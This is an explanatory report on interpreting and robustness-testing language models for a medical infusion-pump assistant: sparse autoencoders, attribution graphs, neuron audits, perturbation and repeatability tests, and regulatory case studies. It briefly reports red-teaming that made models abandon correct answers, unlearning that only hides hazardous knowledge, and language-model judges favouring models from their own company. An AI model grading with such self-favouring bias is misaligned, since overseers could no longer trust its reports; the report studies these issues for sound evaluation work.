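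Reconstruction error is the part of *x* that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. To measure its effect, researchers replace *x* with *x̂* and let the language model continue. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that with the best autoencoders of the time, a swap at one layer usually made a model predict as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. The estimate extrapolates from scaling curves, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is hard to find. Bushnaq also pointed out that papers usually report the loss on a linear scale, which makes it look small.

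A convincing label is also weak evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with random weights. In many settings, the resulting features scored about as well as features from trained models, both on reconstruction and on automated tests of their labels. Adebayo and colleagues found the same weakness in image heat maps that barely changed when they randomised a network.

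In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than simple linear probes. A device maker that already knows which factor to look for should therefore start with a probe, which also takes much less compute. The result is less relevant to the search for unsuspected factors, because training a probe requires labelled examples of the factor.

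### Tracing one answer

Features alone do not explain an answer, because an engineer also needs to know how they affect each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method from Anthropic that draws these effects as an attribution graph:

1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder that predicts what an MLP layer will output from what goes in. Its objective also combines reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty.
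2. Put the transcoder's features in place of the model's MLP neurons, which gives a more readable "replacement model".
3. For the prompt under study, copy the original model's attention patterns and add "error nodes" that make up the remaining difference, so that both models give the same output.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one: its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
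5. Remove minor features and connections. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the explained behaviour.
6. Group features with related meanings by hand.
7. Suppress a group in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Suppose a feature for "infant" has an activation of 2 and connects to a feature for "low dose" with a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2 to that feature's input. If an error node contributes the remaining 0.8, then 40% of the input is unexplained, because error nodes have no readable meaning.

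*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances.

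The graph contained a group of features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, although the word was not in the prompt. Features for pregnancy contributed most to this group, followed by those for blood pressure. The preeclampsia group activated features for symptoms that would confirm the diagnosis, including visual problems. A weaker group represented disorders of the bile ducts and gallbladder. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features in Claude itself, its most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

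This is better evidence than a written rationale, because Lindsey and colleagues intervened on the suspected cause and the answer changed in a medically sensible way. But they chose a textbook case and describe it as a proof of concept. Another prompt described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model asked about chest pain. Features for a blocked heart artery supported that answer but received only weak input from the man's symptoms. The team could not tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses.

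"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also traces a cause of hallucination. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he had not written, apparently because it recognised his name but did not know any of his papers. Suppressing the familiarity features eventually made it decline. A maker could use such a finding to investigate why an assistant answers a dosing question it should have refused. However, the interventions in these experiments had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggests that the paper identifies only part of the mechanism.

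### How much tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even those cover a small fraction of what the model computed. The replacement model also only approximates the original. Before any correction, the best version for a small research model picked the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest predictions. The error nodes correct the output for the prompt under study, but they do not guarantee that the replacement model reaches it the same way the original does.

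The original method takes attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved from "infant" to the place where the model writes the rate, but not why it moved. Nor can it explain a dangerous answer that arose because the information never moved. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to cover attention.

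Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem in a model with their method is only very modest evidence that the model is safe, because they may have missed the part that matters. A trace can support a claim that a model contains a certain mechanism, but a device maker usually needs to show that the model contains no dangerous mechanisms.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed the reason for building autoencoders and transcoders. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers, including its author, had misread the early examples of superposition. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects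 a V shape common to both.

For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. He acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes.

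Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, and traced circuits through them directly. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

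Anthropic published supporting research from its fellows programme in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what a neuron adds to the model's output, whereas most earlier work had examined what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for a Gospel writer. This measure counts that as one concept, so the result does not show that 99% of neurons have a single meaning. Shone and Dunlap also found that an experimenter usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. If the pump assistant had memorised 100 as a safe rate, there would probably be no single neuron to correct.

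Critics mostly question how widely the results apply. According to *Media Monitor*'s summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, again allowing loss to rise by at most 2.9%. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs can tell whether the findings hold for models with non-public designs.

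If Cammarata is right, an engineer could study the model's own parts instead of an imperfect copy. This would eliminate the reconstruction error and the expense of training a transcoder for every model. The number of parts would still be a problem. A model with a million neurons has two million poles, and if 3% of them remain unexplained, that is 60,000 poles. Even a complete list of labels would not show how thousands of active neurons together produce a rate of 100.

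A neuron can be readable without being a good detector. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Smith and colleagues had found much the same for autoencoders.

### What a technical file would need

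The claim "the model represents the patient's age" is too vague to test. A claim fit for a technical file would name the mechanism and its scope, such as "for the 40 drugs on the approved list, the assistant chooses the infant table because a certain group of features is active." An engineer can test this by suppressing the group in questions about infants. The answers should switch to the adult rates in, say, at least 95% of cases. Because any large disturbance might change the rates, the engineer can also check that suppressing a random group of the same size does not.

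Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, explain why such controls matter. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it had not corrected for its many comparisons. Méloux and colleagues report similar false findings from feature attribution, probes and autoencoders on networks with random weights. They recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. In the pump's file, one alternative would be that the features respond to low body weight rather than age, so the questions should include some unusually light adults.

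The evidence also has to cover the intended use. If a maker drew 400 realistic questions and tracing worked for a quarter of them, it would have about 100 usable accounts, probably of the simpler questions. The file would also have to report the other 300. A trained reader needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, so the work could take hundreds of hours before any follow-up tests. Suppressing a known group of features is easier to automate and could cover all 400 questions, as could the simpler test of changing "infant" to "adult" in the question.

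Internal evidence is therefore most useful where tests of outputs could miss a fault. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. A maker that retrains an assistant to stop giving adult rates for infants could face the same problem, and the old answer might return when a question is worded in an unusual way that no test included. Internal evidence can also help investigate a known fault. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its work over the past year from fully reverse-engineering models towards monitoring them and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

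Each model update means repeating the tests. Features from an old transcoder may not match anything in the new model, and Ameisen and colleagues describe the cost of training a new transcoder as significant. Engineers can study neurons without training a transcoder, and after fine-tuning they can compare each neuron with its counterpart in the base model. An entirely new model from a vendor has no such counterparts, so engineers must start the labelling over.

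It is unclear whether a regulator would accept this kind of evidence for a medical device. Article 13 of the AI Act does not prescribe a technique for explaining an output, and none of the explanations that OncoFlow's developers tried in the UK's AI Airlock required looking inside the model.

### Who can look inside

Many makers could not produce the evidence anyway. A firm that rents a hosted model usually receives only text and sometimes token probabilities, while the methods above need much more:

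| Method | What the tester needs | Possible with text access only? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a word in the question | Questions and answers | Yes |
| Probe | Internal activity and labelled examples | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Internal activity on a large amount of text | No |
| Attribution graph | Weights, internal activity and a trained transcoder | No |
| Suppressing neurons or features | The ability to change internal activity during a run | No |

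A maker can get this access by running an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own computers. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that draws attribution graphs for such models. According to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, the library first supported two models, with about one and two billion parameters, and later added one with four billion. These are far smaller than the models most firms rent, so a maker that chose one because its workings can be traced might lose accuracy. The neuron methods need no transcoder, and Cammarata reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

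Alternatively, the vendor could run the tests. The AI Act requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its supplier, and that agreement could provide for the testing. A vendor that wants to keep details from its customer might submit them to the regulator in a confidential master file. The vendor would need the maker's questions, because tracing the model on general medical prompts would not show how it produces infusion rates for infants. Tracing a similar open model is no substitute, since two models can produce the same rate through different computations.

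## How robustness is measured

A manufacturer that cannot inspect the inside of its model can still measure how consistent its answers are. To test the pump assistant, the manufacturer needs realistic questions, a pharmacist-approved answer key, and a rule for when two answers count as equivalent. Engineers then vary one thing at a time, such as the wording or the hospital, and count the answers that change when they should not.

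### Repeated runs

The repeatability test sends each question to the model several times with the same settings. One simple measure is the share of pairs of runs that agree. If nine of ten runs give 10 millilitres an hour and one gives 100, 36 of the 45 pairs agree, or 80%.

Ten runs can easily miss a rare error. If the assistant answers a question with the wrong rate in 5% of runs, the chance that ten runs all give the right one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The engineers would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. According to the MHRA, AutoMedica ran each SmartGuideline query ten times. That is enough to show ordinary variation in wording but not to rule out an occasional mistake.

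Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but outputs can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, traces this to how busy the server is:

1. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding wipes out the 0.1. Subtracting first gives 0.1.
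2. A server processes requests from many customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests are coming in.
3. To save time, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. This changes the order of addition and therefore the last digits of the token scores.
4. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the change can reverse their order. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the texts then drift apart.

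Thinking Machines found that when a model generates text, the same batch gives exactly the same result every time. Variation in its output therefore doesn't come from parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which is a common explanation.

The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 texts gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix slows generation; in a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

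A firm that rents its model cannot control the server's load or install this fix itself. Its engineers may test when the server's load is low and get different answers from those a nurse receives at the busiest hour. Both answers about Feynman's birthplace are correct, but a near tie between "10" and "100" would matter.

### Changing the question but not its meaning

Even a repeatable model may answer differently when someone rephrases the question. To test this, engineers pair each question with a changed version and compare the two answers. If *b* of *n* questions go from right to wrong and *c* go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by (*b* − *c*)/*n*. McNemar's test, which uses only *b* and *c*, is the usual check on whether the fall exceeds chance. Accuracy can stay the same even when many answers change, because *b* and *c* can be equal, so the maker should also report how many answers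 changed.

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, measured accuracy and how often answers changed in 23 models on 8,742 medical cases, without letting the models write out their reasoning. Shuffling the answer options lowered the accuracy of Qwen3.8-27B by only 0.2 percentage points but changed 10.3% of its answers, including changes from one wrong option to another. It raised the accuracy of Baichuan-M3-235B, a medical model, by 1.4 points and changed 16.6% of its answers. An acceptance criterion based on average accuracy would have passed both models.

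A more drastic test removes the familiar answer. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions and wrote out their reasoning:

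| Model | Correct, original | Correct, altered | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, so the drop suggests pattern matching. That is probably part of the explanation, but the altered questions are also harder. A test-taker can answer the original by recognising one good answer, but must confidently reject all the others to choose "none". No doctors took the same test, so nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the added difficulty. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2.7 to 18.9 points.

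*From Small to Large* (2026) removed the answer options from medical questions, and the average accuracy of twelve models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop, because a model that knew 50.9% of the answers and guessed blindly among four options on the rest would score about 63%. A nurse who asks the pump assistant for a rate doesn't give it options to choose from, so a multiple-choice score is likely to overstate how well the assistant will do.

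A steady score is a bad sign when a change to the input should alter the answer. Gu (2025) removed the images from 175 diagnostic questions that could not be answered without them. Most models still scored above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored below 20% because it often refused to answer, which was the safer response. An equivalent test for the pump would be to delete the patient's weight and check that the assistant asks for it.

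### Tone, typing errors and layout

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4, on patient messages, which are written differently from exam questions. The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 posts on a Reddit health forum. The researchers rewrote them in nine ways without changing the medical facts. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the tone anxious or dramatic, added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, and put the text all in capitals or all in lower case. The models had to advise whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

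To separate sensitivity to wording from ordinary randomness, Gourabathina and colleagues also ran the unchanged messages several times and counted only the changes in advice beyond those that occurred between these runs. On average, a rewrite changed the advice about managing at home 7.3 percentage points more often than a repeat did. A dramatic tone had the largest effect, at 12.9 points, and even extra spaces added 6.4. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the models more often told patients who needed care to stay at home.

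A follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), added the comparison with doctors that most such studies lack. Ten physicians judged the same kinds of cases, and none saw two versions of the same case. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three physicians on the original version. GPT-4o matched that view in 91.7% of original cases, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians, but its score fell by 10.1 percentage points when the tone was dramatic.

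A dramatic message might suggest a sicker patient, which could justify changing the advice. The team therefore repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same. Accuracy still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B, while the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. These results show that the models reacted to changes that most of the physicians considered unimportant. They do not show how much steadier physicians are in general, because choosing these cases guarantees that the physicians look steady.

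In the 2025 study, the rewrites led models to recommend too little care, whereas in the 2026 study most models recommended too much, and often more so after a rewrite. A maker therefore can't assume that its product will err on the side of caution. The studies used different models and cases, but both used language models to change the tone, so a maker's tests should include real messages from its intended users.

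### Long conversations

In a chat, the model's input includes earlier turns, and any of them can affect the answer. Suppose a nurse discusses an adult patient, moves on to an infant, and then asks for "the rate". A tester can ask this question about the infant at the start of a new chat and again after two, ten and thirty turns about other patients, then compare the answers.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) describes a careful version of this test for agents that do scientific tasks. Each task runs with and without a disturbance, using the same prompt, tools and settings. The test runs every condition three times from the beginning and separately varies the turn at which the disturbance appears and the number of disturbances. A maker can use this design to distinguish an assistant that struggles with early confusion from one that loses track late in a long chat.

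In their 2025 study, Gourabathina and colleagues also had models diagnose simulated patients. Changes to the text lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 points when the model questioned the patient over several turns and 7.5 points when it read the whole case at once, so conversation does not always make the problem worse.

### New sites, new rules and subgroups

If a maker chooses its test cases at random, every hospital that contributed to development will also appear in the test. The result is then weak evidence of how the system will perform at a hospital with different forms, drug concentrations or patients. To test for distribution shift, the maker holds back whole hospitals, or all records after a certain date, and compares error rates on that data with those from familiar sites.

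*AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on current Australian clinical policy, shows why place and date matter. In July 2026, ten models gave 571 wrong answers when working without the relevant text, and the researchers could trace 153 of them. Of those, 66% followed an Australian rule no longer in force, 22% followed a rule from another country, and 12% matched no known rule. The other 418 errors remain unexplained, so these shares may not hold for all 571. But many of the errors would have been correct in another year or country, and a test set from the wrong place could count them as correct. With live web search, every model improved, reaching 84% to 95% accuracy.

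A product can also perform well on average but poorly for a subgroup. In the 2025 study of patient messages, extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. The pump's maker should therefore set a separate acceptance criterion for infants and include enough infants in the test to check it.

### Deliberate manipulation

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for inputs that make the product break its own rules, within a fixed time or number of attempts. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used automated testers that adapted to each response. Under this testing, a median of 94% of previously correct exam answers became wrong.

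This figure measures how easily a determined person can make the model fail. It does not predict how often a nurse will get a wrong answer, because the testers kept changing the question until the model failed or the budget ran out. A maker should record the budget with the result, since a product that withstands five attempts may fail on the fiftieth.

### Whether newer models are steadier

Models seem to have become less sensitive to the order of answer options. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 100 exam questions. For three of the four, shuffling the options changed accuracy by no more than 5 points in either direction.

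In *From Small to Large* (November 2026), GPT-5.6 Luna had the best score without answer options, but its score still fell sharply. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added keyboard errors to prompts at a rate of 0.1. GPT-5.4's reasoning mode lost an average of 14.7 points, the largest drop among the leading models tested, although it was about as accurate as the standard mode on clean text. Accuracy fell most on school mathematics. The paper concludes that reasoning worsens the effect of such errors, but this may not apply everywhere because the study used 100 questions and compared both modes in only one model family.

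Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) tested how well models predict the output of short programs, a task similar to writing expected results for software tests. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored about 99% on the original programs. With changed inputs, GPT-5.2 fell by 19.5 on the paper's robustness measure, while Gemini 3 Pro held steady. But when a changed input made the program crash, Gemini 3 Pro named the right error only 49% of the time. Models tended to invent a plausible normal output instead. An engineer who used such a model to write a device's tests could end up with no test for the crash.

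*Brittlebench* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was highly accurate on clean prompts but lost more accuracy on altered ones than any other commercial model tested. Claude Opus 4.5 lost up to 6.5 points, depending on the kind of change. In the *AusClinBench* experiments, the ten models answered reworded questions consistently 67% to 93% of the time, but the test used only 15 questions, so one question shifts a score by almost 7 points.

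It is still unclear whether the newest models react to a patient's tone, because the 2026 comparison with physicians used GPT-4o and other older models.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the assistant answers *n* independent questions without an error. Its true failure rate *p* may still be above zero, because the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

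*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 test cases produce no failures, the bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single error in 300 cases raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the maker would then need about 470 cases in total, with no second error, to get back to 1%. Even a 1% bound may be too weak for the pump, because at that failure rate a hospital that asks 1,000 questions a day would get ten wrong answers daily.

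It is tempting to reach 300 by running 30 questions ten times each. But if the assistant gets a question right once, it will probably get it right again, so the repeats add little information. The effective number of independent cases is

*n*ₑ = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

where *N* is the total number of runs, *m* the number of runs per question, and *ρ* the correlation between runs of the same question. A correlation of 0 means that one run tells nothing about the next, and 1 means that all runs of a question succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.8, the 300 runs are worth

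300 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 37

independent cases. If none of them fails, the upper bound is roughly 8%, not 1%. More repeats would hardly help, because even an unlimited number of runs of the same 30 questions would be worth only 37.5 cases. The maker needs new questions to estimate the failure rate, and repeated runs to measure repeatability. It also cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, so it has to take a value from earlier tests or assume the worst, which is that 30 questions count as 30 cases.

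Cases from the same hospital resemble each other too, though usually much less. If 20 hospitals supply 150 questions each and the correlation within a hospital is only 0.02, the 3,000 questions provide about as much information as 750 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. The maker has to count the questions for each subgroup separately. If 150 of the 3,000 questions concern infants and all the answers are correct, the bound for infants is still about 2%.

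These bounds apply only to questions like those in the test. After engineers fix the errors a test reveals, they need new cases for the final count. Rerunning the same test would make the bounds invalid, because the assistant may now handle those particular questions well but similar ones badly.

### Language models as graders

Thousands of test cases produce more text than experts can read, so makers increasingly use a second language model to grade the output. Because the test results then depend on the grader, the maker has to test it as well. Philips did this in the MHRA's AI Airlock with AutoImpression, a product in early development that drafts the "impression", the summary of the main findings in a radiology report.

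Philips started with real reports from a single US hospital. To cover more kinds of abnormal findings, it had a language model write 4,000 synthetic reports in the same format. Language models then wrote impressions for both the real and synthetic reports, and another model, the judge, scored each impression from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness, clarity and groundedness (whether the findings support the impression).

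The company designed three checks on the judge:

- Planted errors: it took 20 real and 20 synthetic reports and made five kinds of clinically relevant change to each, such as swapping left and right or turning a finding into its negation. This gave 100 faulty versions in each set, which the judge should mark down.
- Harmless changes: it made five altered versions of each of 20 reports, using edits that ranged from single characters to the patient's gender. The judge should ignore differences with no clinical meaning.
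- Repeated runs: it ran every evaluation ten times and calculated the standard deviation of the scores.

The first two checks are less distinct than they appear, because Philips also changed organs and sides of the body in the supposedly harmless set. Such a change is harmless only if the findings and the impression change together. The 100 faulty versions in each set also come from 20 reports, so they provide less evidence than 100 independent cases would.

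The MHRA's account of the case does not give the share of planted errors that the judge caught, or the spread of its scores over the ten runs. It does compare the judge with two certified radiologists on 70 impressions. The radiologists accepted 84% of the judge's scores for clarity, 78% for groundedness, 75% for accuracy and 65% for completeness. This is a lenient test, because a person may accept a score shown to them that they would not have given themselves. When the radiologists gave their own scores, one showed fair agreement with the judge and the other somewhat better agreement.

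The judge also made systematic mistakes. It gave high scores, often 9, to nearly everything. It marked impressions down for groundedness because of omissions, which belong under completeness. It rewarded recommendations even when they were inappropriate, such as advice to operate, which radiologists would not normally give. If Philips had used this judge to choose between two versions of its product, it might have picked the one that gave more unsuitable advice.

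Comparing a judge with experts works only if the experts agree with each other. In an earlier step, the two radiologists compared 20 synthetic reports with the originals, and their scores showed no significant correlation except a negative one (−0.52) on how professional the language of the real reports was. The MHRA suggests that there were too few reports or that the radiologists had too little training in the scoring scale. The radiologists agreed fairly well on the 70 impressions. The MHRA recommends replacing the 10-point scale with one of three or five levels.

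The missing detection rate matters because the upper bound on the failure rate depends on how many errors the judge catches. Suppose a judge flags no errors in 300 independent answers. The upper bound is 1% if it catches every error, 1.25% if it catches 80%, and 5% if it catches 20%. False alarms make the failure rate look higher than it is. In 1,000 answers with 20 real errors, a judge that catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers will raise 65 flags, 49 of them false. The maker can correct for missed errors and false alarms, but only after measuring how often each occurs on answers that experts have already graded.

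Newer judges have similar problems. Afrasyab cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four leading models judge whether the replies dealt properly with the missing information. On a sample of 50 replies, the judges approved 66% to 84%, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%. Judges also tended to favour models from their own company, enough to change which model looked safest. The test was flawed because 14 of the 33 different prompts in the sample were still answerable after the cut. But the clinicians and the judges saw the same replies, so this does not explain why the judges were more lenient.

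Philips needed a judge because a correct summary can be worded in many ways. The pump's maker can avoid most of these difficulties when checking the rate itself, because ordinary software can extract the number, unit and patient group and compare them with the answer key.

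## How a generative system is made more robust

When tests reveal wrong answers, a product's maker often cannot retrain the model because a vendor owns it. But the maker controls the software around the model, and can choose the model's input, limit its output, move the critical decision into ordinary code, or have the product withhold an answer when the model's confidence is low.

### Retrieval from approved sources

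With retrieval, a search adds an approved table to the model's prompt, so the model can take an infusion pump's rate from the table instead of relying on its training. This reduces invented and outdated answers, and the maker can replace an old table without changing the model. Retrieval doesn't help if the search returns the adult table for an infant, if the model doesn't use it, or if the table is wrong.

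In the UK's AI Airlock, the MHRA and AutoMedica used SmartGuideline to test whether retrieval could resolve the main regulatory concerns about language models in medical devices, especially hallucinations and answers that vary between runs. The tool searches a structured database of guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and some drug entries from the British National Formulary (BNF), a standard UK prescribing reference.

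AutoMedica ran the tests in February 2025. Doctors received random questions drawn from NICE or BNF material and answered them with either SmartGuideline or GPT-4o, without knowing which. Reviewers checked every answer by hand for hallucinations and omissions. An omission meant the tool gave no answer or wrongly stated that it lacked the information. AutoMedica expected GPT-4o to hallucinate in about 5% of answers and SmartGuideline in none. It calculated that it needed at least 203 answers from each tool for a 90% chance of detecting that difference.

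| Version tested | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | SmartGuideline | 413 | 0 | 35 (8.5%) |
| Early | GPT-4o | 80 | 6 (7.5%) | 0 |
| Revised | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Revised | GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

(The MHRA's workshop report gives the same 35 omissions out of 333 tests, not 413.)

The early version searched only NICE guidelines, although many questions were about prescribing and side effects. Performance improved once AutoMedica added BNF data. Strict safety rules also made the early version fail when questions were worded slightly differently, and the revised version sometimes still did. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs referral, but gave no response when asked for the "referral criteria".

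If the 436 questions were independent, the result implies a 95% upper bound of about 0.7% on SmartGuideline's hallucination rate. This supports the hypothesis, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of retrieval, because SmartGuideline also had stricter rules about when to answer. A third group of answers, from GPT-4o with the same guideline passages in its prompt, would have separated the two effects.

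The analysis of what caused GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations found 12 cases of correct information that did not match the source material, 8 wrong guideline sources and 7 factual errors, with some overlap. A model without access to the guidelines can hardly avoid the first kind. Counting only factual errors lowers GPT-4o's hallucination rate to 1.6%. The other system made no factual errors, a difference that would still arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time if the systems were equally good.

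To measure variation, AutoMedica compared the ten answers to each of 1,000 queries. Two scores for overlapping words and phrases, on which identical texts score 1, were 0.58 and 0.69. Two scores for similarity of meaning were 94% and 97%. The MHRA's summary calls the outputs deterministic, but these figures show that the wording varied. The MHRA describes most of the variation as differences in phrasing, but such scores can miss a change from 10 to 100, so a count of queries whose ten answers contained different doses would have been more useful.

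AutoMedica then multiplied a score for likelihood by one for severity. GPT-4o scored 3 × 3 = 9, a high risk, and SmartGuideline scored 2 × 1 = 2, a low risk. SmartGuideline's score is low partly because its omissions and hallucinations were both given the lowest severity. Omissions were rated this way because an empty answer gives a clinician nothing to act on, though a clinician who gets no answer may still delay treatment or rely on memory. Hallucinations were rated this way because SmartGuideline had produced none, but severity describes how bad an error would be, not how often it happens. With GPT-4o's severity of 3, SmartGuideline would score 2 × 3 = 6 under the scheme's rule of combining the highest likelihood with the highest severity.

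In a separate session, 19 trainee general practitioners tried the tool. All of them thought the answers had at least moderate support in clinical consensus, and 83% found them at least moderately explainable. However, 28% saw a potential for bias. They attributed this mainly to guidelines that do not represent diverse populations, a fault that retrieval carries into the answers.

The MHRA concluded that official guidance should encourage retrieval, and that the agency should explore how to fit such techniques into existing risk management. It also wants guidance to stress monitoring after sale, including the Yellow Card scheme, through which users report device problems. Its reason is that hallucinations may be too rare to appear in tests before sale. For example, a true rate of 0.5% would be compatible with AutoMedica's result and would still produce 50 hallucinations in 10,000 queries.

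### How much invented content is acceptable

At the MHRA's workshop on 28 February 2025, participants discussed what a regulator should do about the hallucinations that remain. Some proposed three levels of use. Language models would not work autonomously where an error could be severe. They could write clinical documents and summaries under close supervision, and would have more freedom in administration, research support and patient engagement.

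It is debatable whether patient engagement belongs in the safest group. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests that patient-facing functions may carry more severe consequences because patients cannot check the output.

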